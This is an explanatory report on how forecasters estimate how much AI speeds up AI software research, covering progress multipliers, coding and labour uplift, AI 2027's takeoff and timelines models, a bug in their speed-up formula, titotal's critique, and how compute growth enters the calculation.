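# How much AI speeds up AI software research: the multipliers in forecasts and the evidence for them

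## What the multiplier measures

AI companies use their own systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and much of that work goes into building the next generation of AI systems. If this help speeds up research, better systems arrive sooner and can then help more. Forecasters disagree about how strong this feedback loop is. AI assistance might add only a little to the progress that spending on chips and staff already drives, or it could produce several years of progress in one.

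Forecasters usually express AI's effect on AI software research as a multiplier, the number of times faster the research moves with AI help than without it. AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, depends heavily on such multipliers. Estimates range from barely above 1 to 12 and higher. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but a good deal of it comes from people using "speed-up" for different quantities.

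### Compute, software and effective compute

An AI model can improve because its developer spends more computing power ("compute") on training it, or because the developer uses the same compute better, through new algorithms, better data and better training methods. Software progress means the second kind of improvement. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the part of AI 2027 that deals with the multipliers, concentrates on software because software improvements feed back into AI research faster. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture at scale.

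Effective compute combines growth in compute and improvements in algorithms into one measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defined it for a pilot survey of forecasters by comparing an earlier, weaker model with a later, stronger one. The increase in effective compute is how many times the earlier model's compute the developer would have needed to match the later model's performance with the earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. For example, if the later model used twice as much compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, then effective compute rose fourfold.

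Because the two factors multiply, their contributions are easier to compare in doublings, which add. In a hypothetical year, training compute grows fourfold and software makes each unit of compute worth four times as much. Effective compute then grows 16-fold, which is four doublings, two from compute and two from software. Software "supplies half" of progress in the sense that it accounts for half of the doublings.

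Any estimate of software's share of progress depends on what "the same performance" means and on the direction of the comparison. Researchers have often measured performance by a model's accuracy at predicting text, but METR notes that this misses the later stages of training that produce reasoning models, so it instead imagined a panel of experts judging the models' economic value. The comparison can measure how much less compute today's algorithms need to match an old model, or how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a new one. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that the second number is far larger, because old methods may scale badly to new abilities; a human chess champion who studied for billions of years would still lose to the top engines. The second number is also harder to measure.

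### The counterfactual

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the progress multiplier by comparing two hypothetical versions of the leading AI company, one that uses AI to speed up its software research and one that does not. Both have the same human staff and the same compute, and neither may expand its compute by more than a token amount (they suggest about 1%). The multiplier is the number of weeks the company without AI would need to match one week of research at the company with it.

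A company working "without AI" may still run experiments on AI models, since they are what its researchers study, and may use them in fixed roles such as generating training data. It may not let them help choose, design or code the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland's wording bars only AI systems from after 2024, so their multiplier leaves out whatever help older tools gave. They also set staff and compute by projecting past growth as if nobody had automated anything, so the baseline doesn't change if a company stops hiring because AI does the work.

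The multiplier compares a company's pace of research with what it would have been over the same period without AI, not with its pace in the past. A company may move twice as fast as it did a year ago because it hired well or found a fruitful method, with AI contributing only part of the gain. Conversely, if good ideas are getting harder to find, research would have slowed down without AI, so AI may be speeding up a company's research a lot even if its pace looks flat.

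### From coding uplift to the overall rate

This report distinguishes four quantities. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI help than without it. Labour uplift is the same ratio for all the human work in AI research, including reading results, arguing about them and deciding what to try next. The progress multiplier, as defined above, applies to software progress. The overall progress rate is how fast capabilities improve from software progress and compute growth together.

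An example shows how they connect. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

If coding takes half of research labour and AI makes it 2x faster, the coding in a five-day week shrinks from 2.5 days to 1.25, while the other work still takes 2.5. The week's work now takes 3.75 days, so labour uplift is 5 / 3.75, or 1.33x.

Software progress may not rise by the same 1.33x, because researchers also need experiment compute, the computing power they use to test ideas. When they work faster, they have less compute for the same amount of work and end up waiting for results. If software progress grows with the square root of labour, the progress multiplier is √1.33, or 1.15x.

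Finally, suppose that software supplies half of all progress and that compute keeps growing at its old pace. The overall progress rate is then 0.5 × 1.15 + 0.5 × 1, or about 1.08x. The invented company above would go from four doublings a year to about 4.3. Doubling coding speed would therefore make capabilities advance about 8% faster.

Much larger coding uplifts do not change the picture much, as long as the other assumptions stay put:

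| Coding uplift | Labour uplift | Progress multiplier | Overall progress rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.15x | 1.08x |
| 10x | 1.82x | 1.35x | 1.17x |
| 100x | 1.98x | 1.41x | 1.20x |
| unlimited | 2x | 1.41x | 1.21x |

The ceiling in the labour column is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process cannot save more time than that part originally took. Even if writing code took no time, the other half of the week's work would take as long as before.

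Kokotajlo and Lifland think the argument from Amdahl's law fails as a general limit on the multiplier, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks to the same standard. An AI might be no help with carrying out experiments, which takes up half of researchers' time, but be far better than people at choosing which ones to run. By reducing wasted experiments, it could more than double the pace of progress even if coding took as long as before. They call this ability research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They also expect a company that could produce code almost instantly to reorganise its research around it, so they guess that coding about 100x faster would make software progress about 5x faster, against 1.41x in the table. Neither figure is a measurement, and they differ because of different assumptions about how much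 researchers can change what they do once coding is fast.

Even without better taste, people shift their time. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, with which he notes colleagues disagree, models this with standard production functions from economics, which describe how far more of one input can make up for less of another. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, his formulas give the 1.33x of the example. If one can partly replace the other, as in the common Cobb-Douglas form, a 2x coding uplift gives 2^0.5, or 1.41x. If substitution is easier still (an elasticity of 2), the result is 1.5x. The range is narrow at 2x but widens quickly as coding uplift grows.

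A fifth quantity, code output, is often used in place of coding uplift. The same reallocation makes the two differ, because researchers who code faster may also spend more of the day coding. In one of Kwa's cases, each person produces 8x as much code but coding uplift is 4.2x, because the hours spent on code have almost doubled.

Kwa started from a real figure of that sort. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had reported that its contributors merged 8x as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of research time and the new lines are worth as much as the old ones, which is a big assumption, labour uplift is about 2.8x. Raising that to the power of 0.55, instead of taking its square root, makes research progress about 1.8x faster. In April 2026 Anthropic had put AI's contribution to its overall pace "well short of" a doubling.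 This and the 8x figure can both be true, because one measures overall pace and the other measures the amount of code merged.

### A faster rate and a one-off gain

A one-off gain moves a company ahead once without changing its pace, while a progress multiplier adds to the company's lead for as long as it lasts. Suppose an AI system finds a trick that halves the cost of training. For the invented company above, whose software efficiency doubles every six months, the trick is worth six months of software progress, after which the company advances at its previous pace. A progress multiplier of 1.15x provides a smaller gain in the first year, when twelve months of work yield a little under fourteen months of progress. It takes somewhat more than three years to build up the same six-month lead, and the lead keeps growing after that.

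A constant multiplier raises progress to a faster but steady rate, so neither case is yet an explosion. Progress keeps speeding up only if the multiplier rises as the systems improve.

In its survey, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. At that pace, a year's worth of progress would take four months. The median answer was 20% among eight specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among ten "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions. The sample is tiny, and METR treats the results as only suggestive.

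This threefold acceleration applies to the overall rate of progress. If software supplies half of progress and compute growth does not speed up (both groups thought a marked acceleration there unlikely), tripling the overall rate takes a progress multiplier of 5, because 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. If the progress multiplier is the square root of the labour uplift, as in the example, that would require a labour uplift of 25x.

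### Milestones and the capabilities index

Forecasters tie values of the multiplier to milestones. In AI 2027, a Superhuman Coder (SC) does all the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineers, but much faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The corresponding milestone in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the Automated Coder (AC). It marks the full automation of coding, when a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) matches the best human researchers in all parts of AI research, including research taste, and is also much faster and cheap enough to run in many copies. SC and AC concern the first link of the chain, so either could arrive while the progress multiplier is still modest. SAR removes the human bottleneck on choosing experiments, though experiments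 still need compute.

Measuring the overall progress rate requires a common scale for models that may be years apart. No single benchmark (a standard set of test problems) works for long, because it soon becomes too easy for newer models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. If steady progress adds the same number of points each year, scores rising faster means a higher overall progress rate.

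Figures from inside Anthropic show how much individual productivity gains can differ from the speedup in a company's progress. METR published an investigation of the company in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over the preceding year, the company's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave the staff figure little weight because people had answered quickly and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as a company's acceleration. The 1.9x figure is not a progress multiplier either, because it compares Anthropic with its own past, and METR had to judge separately how much of the change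 came from AI.

### What could fix the number

No company has an AI-free copy of itself to compare against, so every estimate of the progress multiplier is inferred from something easier to observe. Randomized trials, which randomly assign who may use AI on which task, give the cleanest evidence of cause and effect, but they usually measure coding uplift, the first step in the chain. Company records show code output, which Kwa prefers to coding uplift as a basis for estimating labour uplift because it also reflects what researchers choose to spend their time on. Code output is a poor guide if AI-written code is wordier or less useful than the code it replaces.

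Researchers can use surveys to ask about any of the four quantities directly, but surveys are easy to get wrong. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier evidence that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Tests in which AI agents work on research problems provide evidence about the part of the job that coding trials leave out.

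Capability trends measure the results of research, from which forecasters infer AI's contribution. Besides the ECI, forecasters use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. To isolate AI's contribution to either trend, they must first remove the effects of compute growth and any lucky breakthroughs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) argues for estimating uplift directly where possible, on the grounds that time horizon may be too poorly defined to determine a forecast's parameters.

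METR's investigators at Anthropic had nearly all of these at once. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of their evidence, which includes internal benchmark scores, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff surveys, counts of code and about 15 interviews. Outsiders can check much less of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report adds that the evidence the investigators saw often allowed more than one reading.

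## How AI 2027 estimated its multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland had little evidence of this kind when they estimated the multiplier in April 2025. They relied mostly on their own reasoning about how an AI company does research, added a few small surveys, and fed the results into a simulation. Their takeoff forecast covers the period from a Superhuman Coder (SC) in March 2027 to superintelligence. A companion timelines forecast covers the period before the SC and has its own multipliers and code.

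### From human years to calendar months

The takeoff forecast has four milestones. The first two are the superhuman coder (SC) and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). For each, a company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as the best human. The third, the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), is twice as far above the company's best researcher as the best is above the median, measured in doublings of the value of their work. The fourth, artificial superintelligence (ASI), is far better than the best human at every cognitive task.

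For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help, with a fixed staff and fixed compute. They then assigned progress multipliers to the milestones at both ends and ran a simulation in which the multiplier rises exponentially from the lower value to the higher one, to estimate how much calendar time the gap would take.

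For example, humans alone would need about four years to get from SC to SAR, and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 over that step. If it climbs as the work gets done, passing 11 at the halfway point, the step takes about 0.4 years. The published median is 0.3 years, partly because AI 2027 gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR, in which case the step would take no time.

| Milestone | Human-only time to the next milestone, median (80% interval) | Progress multiplier | Projected arrival, median (80% interval) |
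|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of zero | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| SAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| SIAR | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| ASI | none | 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The three medians for human-only time add up to 118 years, which the multipliers reduce to about one year of calendar time. Halving all the multipliers would double the calendar time to about two years.

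The wide intervals in the last column reflect uncertainty about how hard the remaining research is, but not about how much AI would speed it up. Each run of the simulation draws a different human-only time but uses the same multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland list uncertainty about the multipliers among the things they had no time to model.

The human-only times are also judgments, though some are more structured than others. For SC to SAR, AI 2027 guessed two years if the missing skills only need new training environments, and five years if those environments also need much more compute or if the obstacle is an unsolved scientific problem.

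AI 2027 estimated the work needed to get from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) using a rule for diminishing returns, in which every doubling of total research effort improves the AI's research ability by the same factor. It put the effort needed to automate a median researcher at 10 years of work at the 2025 rate, and the effort to get from there to a SAR at 5 more, so the total grows 1.5-fold. It defines the jump from SAR to SIAR as twice as large, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34. The jump therefore takes about 19 years of work. If the earlier step takes 10 years instead of 5, the same rule gives 60 years.

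AI 2027 also includes estimates from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who expected a slower pace. Their combined median was 0.55 years from SC to SAR and one year from SAR to SIAR. AI 2027's simulation gave 0.3 years for the second step.

### Where the 5x for a Superhuman Coder comes from

To get from coding about 100 times as fast to software progress about 5 times as fast, Kokotajlo and Lifland looked for ways in which nearly free coding would let a company get more out of its compute, and multiplied the gains together:

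| Effect of nearly free coding | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| Moving compute quickly to the most important project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and doomed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8 to 1 |

The largest factor, 1.5 to 3, comes from concentrating a company's compute on its best team. Suppose that team normally gets 20% of the compute. AI 2027 estimates that giving it everything would speed it up only about 1.5x today, because the chips would sit idle or do minor work while the team wrote its next experiment. With an SC, the next experiment would be ready almost at once, and the team could go nearly 5x faster. The company as a whole gains less because the other teams have to wait, and the size of the factor depends on how much more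 valuable the favoured project is than the ones it displaces. AI 2027 had no data on this.

The other gains come from better use of experiments. SCs could check the code for bugs before each run, watch the run overnight when no human would, and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could also test more variables at once.

Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the five factors' ranges gives the model's central estimate of 5.8x. The 90% interval is 3.4x to 10x. Setting every factor to its low end or every factor to its high end gives a much wider range, 1.9x to 18x. The interval is narrower because errors in separate factors tend to cancel if they are independent. These errors probably aren't, because the same people guessed all five factors from the same picture of research. If they underestimated the shortage of compute for one factor, they are likely to have underestimated it for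 the others. They say that their real uncertainty is larger than the interval.

AI 2027 then rounded to 5x, which it calls "just a guess". One reason to raise the figure was that the list of factors ignores any help an SC might give in choosing experiments. A reason to lower it was that the same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the SAR, using a longer list of factors that included better research taste, and AI 2027 rejected that result as implausibly high.

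The 417 is one reason to doubt the method, and the survey material gives another. In March 2024, in a separate study that the forecast draws on, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster capabilities would advance if their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. The geometric mean of their direct answers was about 5x. They also estimated the gains from individual effects, such as catching bugs beforehand and running smaller experiments, and those gains multiplied together to about 14x, nearly three times their direct estimate of the overall effect. Five people are too few to establish a general correction, but if the SC estimate were inflated to the same degree, 5.8x would fall to about 2x.

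### The surveys behind the later multipliers

AI 2027 did not base its 5x multiplier for the superhuman coder (SC) directly on any survey. Surveys informed its estimates from the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) onwards, where it set aside its list of factors and used two other methods.

One estimate begins with a company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast on unchanged compute, so they have a thirtieth as much compute per hour of their own work. In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median answer that a tenfold cut in compute would slow them to 60% of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because work at the leading companies depends more on compute, and extrapolated to a thirtyfold cut. They got 22% of normal speed, which gives a multiplier of roughly 7x (30 × 0.22). Their formula actually gives 26%, which would make the multiplier nearly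 8x. Lowering the poll's median from 60% to 40% affected the result far more, since 60% would have given 14x.

AI 2027 multiplied this 7x by 3 to account for having 30 times as many workers, a factor the forecasters estimated themselves. The next factor came from a survey of eight of their friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They were asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25x, higher than the 4x the forecasters had expected. Because a real company already has some excellent researchers, AI 2027 used the square root of this figure, 2.5x. After a deduction because AI copies are so similar to one another, the total came to 26x, with a 90% interval of 8x to 139x.

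The other method starts from the employee survey's direct answer of about 5x. That question was about the overall pace of capabilities, so AI 2027 doubled the answer to get the effect on software progress alone, then multiplied by the same 2.5x for quality. This gave 24x, with an interval of 5 to 112. AI 2027 called the close agreement between the two methods surprising and settled on 25x. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both estimates include the 2.5x from the eight friends. The rest of one estimate is based on five interviews, and the rest of the other on a poll of six and two guesses.

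For the SIAR, AI 2027 returned to the eight friends, whose median estimate was that research taste alone makes a 3.25x difference between a company of median researchers and a company of the best. An SIAR is two such steps above a SAR, so its multiplier is the SAR's 25x times 3.25 squared (about 10), or roughly 250x. The ASI's 2,000x is eight times higher, a rough extrapolation of the same step.

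The higher multipliers in the table are further from anything anyone had observed. The surveyed researchers were comparing people they knew. AI 2027 assumed that the differences continue at the same rate well above the best of those people, on the grounds that research ability shows no sign of levelling off at the top of the human range.

### The line of code that raises the rate

The companion model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses the multiplier for the period before the SC. It first estimates how many months of progress at the 2024 pace separate current AI from an SC, using two methods. One extends the trend in time horizons. The other, called "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, and adds time for skills the benchmark leaves out, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic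 feedback.

Both methods then pass through the same speed-up calculation, which needs a multiplier for the present and one for the SC. For the present, Jurkovic guessed that the AI tools of 2022–2024 made software progress 3–30% faster. For the SC, Jurkovic's median was 5.5x, with an 80% interval of 2 to 20, and Lifland's was 8.5x, with an interval of 2.5 to 40. Unlike the takeoff simulation, this one draws a new value from those intervals on every run. With the variable names shortened, the line of code that connects present and future is:

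```
software_rate = (1 + present) * ((1 + SC) / (1 + present)) ** progress_fraction
```

Here `present` and `SC` are the two multipliers minus one, and `progress_fraction` rises from 0 to 1 as the months of work get done. With a present multiplier of 1.1 and an SC multiplier of 8.5, the ratio of SC to present is 7.73. At the start, the exponent is 0 and the rate is 1.1. At the midpoint, the rate is 1.1 × √7.73, or 3.06. At the end, it is 1.1 × 7.73, or 8.5. The next lines average this rate with a rate for compute growth.

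In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note that this line contained a bug. They had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, which is AI's contribution. In the example that part grows 75-fold, from 0.1 to 7.5, so the midpoint should have been 1 + 0.1 × √75, or 1.87.

| Share of the way to SC | Rate as coded | Rate as intended |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| ¼ | 1.83 | 1.29 |
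| ½ | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| ¾ | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 1 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The coded and intended formulas give the same speedup at the start and end of the path to the SC, but differ everywhere in between. A quarter of the way there, AI nearly doubles the pace of software research under the coded formula but adds less than 30% under the intended one. If 40 months of work at the 2024 pace remain and compute growth stays constant, the work takes about 21 months under the coded formula and about 26 under the intended one. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the discrepancy shifts their median date for the SC by about nine months.

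### Objections to the multiplier

Six months before that note, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, had found the same weakness in a different way. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025, examines the timelines code and its assumptions at length. titotal shared a draft with Lifland before publishing it.

The critique's main test of the speed-up formula was to run it backwards. Nothing about 2025 makes it a special starting point, so a formula that describes how AI help grows should also give sensible values for earlier years. When run back to 2022, the formula gave a rate of about 0.6, compared with its present value of about 1.1. Taken as a multiplier, 0.6 would mean that AI tools had been slowing research down. It also contradicts Jurkovic's own estimate that AI tools had sped up research by between 3% and 30% compared with no tools.

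This objection is correct, and the table above shows why. The coded formula multiplies the whole rate, including the part due to human researchers, so going back in time shrinks the humans' contribution along with the AI's. At a point in the past half as far from the present as the SC is, measured by the amount of work, the coded software rate is 0.40 and the intended rate is 1.01. The intended formula levels off at 1, as it should when AI help disappears.

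titotal drew a further conclusion that does not survive the correction. To make the coded formula give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, one would have to set the SC multiplier at a mere 1.17. But this is a property of the faulty line. Once only AI's contribution grows, a multiplier near 1 in 2022, 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 at the SC fit on one curve. The backcast therefore refutes the path between the endpoints and has no bearing on whether 8.5 is too high.

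The critique also objects that the model has many parameters and little data behind them, which is correct for the multiplier. The present value was one forecaster's guess, and the SC values come from the reasoning described above. No one could have measured the multiplier of a system that did not exist, but the forecasters could have measured or bounded the present value and shown their uncertainty about later values in the results. Lifland and Jurkovic showed that uncertainty with wide intervals, but the takeoff forecast did not.

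These guesses are one of the main reasons the benchmarks-and-gaps model gives early dates, although the multiplier's present value is close enough to 1 to look like a minor correction. According to titotal, removing the speed-ups from Lifland's version of the model moves its median date for the SC four years later. Another reader who ran the code got a smaller shift, from about the end of 2028 to March 2031.

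### Objections to the time-horizon curve

A large part of the critique concerns the shape of the time-horizon trend before any speed-up from AI. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total never exceeds 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, whatever the horizon was at the start.

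That makes the forecast oddly insensitive to how good AI is today. When one reader lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for the SC was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved out to 2035. titotal accepts that a curve that reaches infinity might serve as an approximation over a short period, but objects that this particular curve needs good evidence and has little.

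Lifland and Jurkovic had offered two main reasons to expect accelerating growth in time horizons. Time horizons had doubled faster in 2024–2025 than over the longer period since 2019, and going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. According to the critique, the recent acceleration could be a one-off gain, and long tasks may be harder for AI because there are fewer examples to learn from. Neither side could settle the question with the data then available. The objection to the specific curve holds, because the 10% figure was not derived from anything and the April version treated it as certain, but some form of accelerating growth remained possible.

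If AI tools already helped researchers in 2024, they caused some of that year's faster growth in time horizons. A model that builds this acceleration into its trend and then adds a multiplier for AI help counts that part twice. The model's "exponential" runs also grow faster than exponentially, because the speed-up calculation applies to them too.

A separate dispute concerns RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic showed an S-shaped curve, fitted to past scores, that puts mastery of the benchmark in 2026. The simulation doesn't use that fit, but draws the date from ranges that the forecasters chose themselves, which differ from it. At first titotal called this a falsehood, but withdrew the word because a table in the forecast listed the chosen ranges. The remaining complaint, that readers would assume the fitted curve produced the result, is fair. A second complaint, that an unconstrained fit would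 show scores levelling off almost at once, is weaker. Reference solutions score far above that level, so Lifland and Jurkovic had good grounds for setting the ceiling higher.

The critique ends with six curves, none of which titotal endorses. Each fits the time-horizon data under a plausible account of which points to trust. AI 2027's own curve, with the median parameters Jurkovic chose, reaches Jurkovic's threshold for an SC in mid-2026. A curve that treats the pace of 2024–2025 as the new normal reaches it in mid-2027, a gently accelerating one in mid-2029, and METR's plain exponential in 2031. A curve that flattens out at ten-hour tasks never reaches it.

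This argument about time horizons also matters for the multiplier. If forecasters can't distinguish a steady trend from an accelerating one using data on eleven models, they can't determine how much of any acceleration comes from AI doing research. They can fit the same points with a large multiplier on a slow underlying trend or a small multiplier on a fast one, and the two fits lead to very different forecasts of what happens once coding is automated.

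### What the authors conceded and what they kept

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in a comment soon afterwards and promised titotal $500 under their bounty programme for errors. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model's typical output. They dropped an argument for superexponential growth based on the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it. The critique had shown that this argument, if it supported either conclusion, supported the opposite one. They accepted that RE-Bench perhaps should not be in the model at all. They said they would explain that the "exponential" case accelerates once AI help is included, and that the RE-Bench dates were adjusted by judgment.

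At the time, they conceded nothing about the speed-up formula. They wrote that they had not looked into that part of the critique in depth and that the size of the effect seemed reasonable to them. The December note shows that they should have looked, because it reports a bug in the part of the model that the backcast had called into question. The bug made the model predict an earlier SC.

Lifland had by then already made other changes to the model, mostly before the critique appeared and at the suggestion of another reader, Peter Johnson. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the new version moved Lifland's median for the SC from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other. The change with the largest effect was to how the model converts AI help into progress. The April model applied the multiplier directly to the pace of software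 research. The May model combines labour and compute into research effort and assumes that every doubling of total effort yields the same progress, so research gets harder as effort accumulates. This added 13 months in one method and 8 in the other. Letting superexponential growth begin later, with a probability that rises with the time horizon, added 5 months in the time-horizon method and subtracted 1 in the other.

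titotal thought the new version better in some respects, especially in treating the 10% as uncertain, but found the delayed acceleration even harder to justify. The authors' answer was that the argument for acceleration gets stronger as tasks get longer. Moving from a 100-year task to a 1,000-year task seems easier to them than moving from one day to ten.

They still concluded that an SC by 2027 was a serious possibility, and the updated models gave it a probability of roughly 25–40% by the end of that year. In a fuller answer in December 2025, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the mistakes added up to a bad model. That month they also added a disclaimer to both forecasts, saying that these rely substantially on intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. In doing so,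 they conceded most of what the critique had asked for on the multipliers.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

The remaining disagreement is about what such a model is for. In titotal's view, a model needs a strong conceptual justification or a successful test against existing data before anyone bases decisions on it. Readers who see graphs, code and appendices will assume that the results follow from evidence, and some have made life decisions based on AI 2027. A more complicated model is often worse, on this view, because each extra parameter is another way for the modelers' expectations to influence the results unnoticed.

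The authors defend their takeoff model as the least bad one available. They wanted to show where their estimates came from and to give others something to improve on. They say they wrote the scenario and the models side by side over several months, and used the takeoff model largely to check a story they already found plausible, though it did influence which milestones and multipliers the story contains. Many readers thought the model played a larger role. Because the model and the scenario were developed together, their agreement is not independent support for either.

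Other readers praised the critique but had some sympathy for the forecasting exercise. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thezvi calls the critique high quality and says that the way to get such criticism is to post a wrong answer at length and then make the model less wrong. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by an admirer of the critique who had earlier tried the simulation with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero, because the curve looked suspicious. The simulation let that reader reject one assumption and still see what followed from the rest.

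The case for modeling the multiplier explicitly is fairly strong. A forecast that leaves it out and extends a past trend still assumes that AI's help with research will add no further acceleration. An informal belief that "AI will speed things up a lot" gives no value for 2022, so the backcast could not have shown it to be wrong. The formula did give a value for 2022, which was wrong, and correcting the formula shifted the forecast by nine months. An explicit model still cannot supply the missing evidence. The corrected formula connects 1.1 to 8.5 more sensibly, but both numbers are still guesses.

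*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) has since replaced both models. It puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old timelines model did, in significant part because it assumes smaller speed-ups before that point.

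## How compute growth enters the calculation

The multipliers described so far apply to software, but AI companies also train their models on more chips each year. More compute improves models directly through larger training runs, and researchers also need it to test the ideas that produce software progress. AI 2027 handled the direct effect with a simple average. Estimating how much a shortage of compute for experiments would slow AI-assisted research is much harder, and forecasters disagree sharply about it.

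### Averaging the two rates

In AI 2027's timelines code, this line comes shortly after the one that sets the software rate (with one variable name changed for readability):

```
total_rate = (software_rate + compute_rate) / 2
```

The software and compute rates are both multiples of a normal pace, which counts as 1. Lifland and Jurkovic weighted them equally because they thought software had supplied half of AI progress in 2024. The code also sets a date after which compute growth slows. If the software rate is 5, halving compute growth from 1 to 0.5 lowers the overall rate from 3 to 2.75.

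| Software rate | Overall rate, normal compute growth | Half the growth | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| 25 | 13.00 | 12.75 | 12.50 |

Under this rule, halving compute growth always lowers the overall rate by 0.25. That hardly matters at a software rate of 5, but it matters a great deal while AI's help is still small. A 10% software speed-up raises the overall rate by 0.05, while halving compute growth lowers it by five times as much. Software progress would have to be 1.5x as fast to offset the halving. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* applies the same rule with compute held constant, so software progress ten times as fast makes overall progress five times as fast.

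The code also halves the human contribution to software progress from another date onwards. How much this reduces progress depends on how people and AI work together. If AI multiplies whatever people achieve, a software rate of 5 falls to 2.5. If AI's contribution is separate, the rate falls by only 0.5, to 4.5. The code takes the geometric mean of the two results, about 3.35. With compute growth halved as well, the overall rate is about 1.9, compared with 3 before either change.

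The equal weights are a reasonable approximation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published estimates of growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at large scale range from 2.5x for the initial stage of training alone to 10x for the whole process. If compute grows 4.5x a year, software accounts for 38% to 60% of the doublings in effective compute. A software rate of 5 would then give an overall rate between 2.5 and 3.4.

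### Holding compute fixed

The takeoff forecast leaves out compute growth. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold hardware fixed, and their human-only times assume that researchers are not allowed to train any system with more compute than the SC took. They focused on software because its feedback is faster. The forecast also covers only about a year, so compute growth would add roughly one normal year of hardware progress, far less than the 118 years of human software research in the forecast's medians.

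Under the averaging rule, omitting compute growth makes the forecast slightly too slow, if anything. At a software rate of 5, normal compute growth would add 20% to software's contribution, and at 25 it would add only 4%. But with hardware held constant, the compute available for experiments doesn't grow either, and the forecast's multipliers have to account for this. A better algorithm also doesn't produce a better model until the company trains one with it. The AI Futures Project's simulation has included this delay since 2026.

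A more serious problem is that software gains may depend on compute growth. The averaging rule treats the two as separate, so a better algorithm counts as much on a small training run as on a large one. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that, in the initial stage of training, algorithmic efficiency improved about 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the largest scale.

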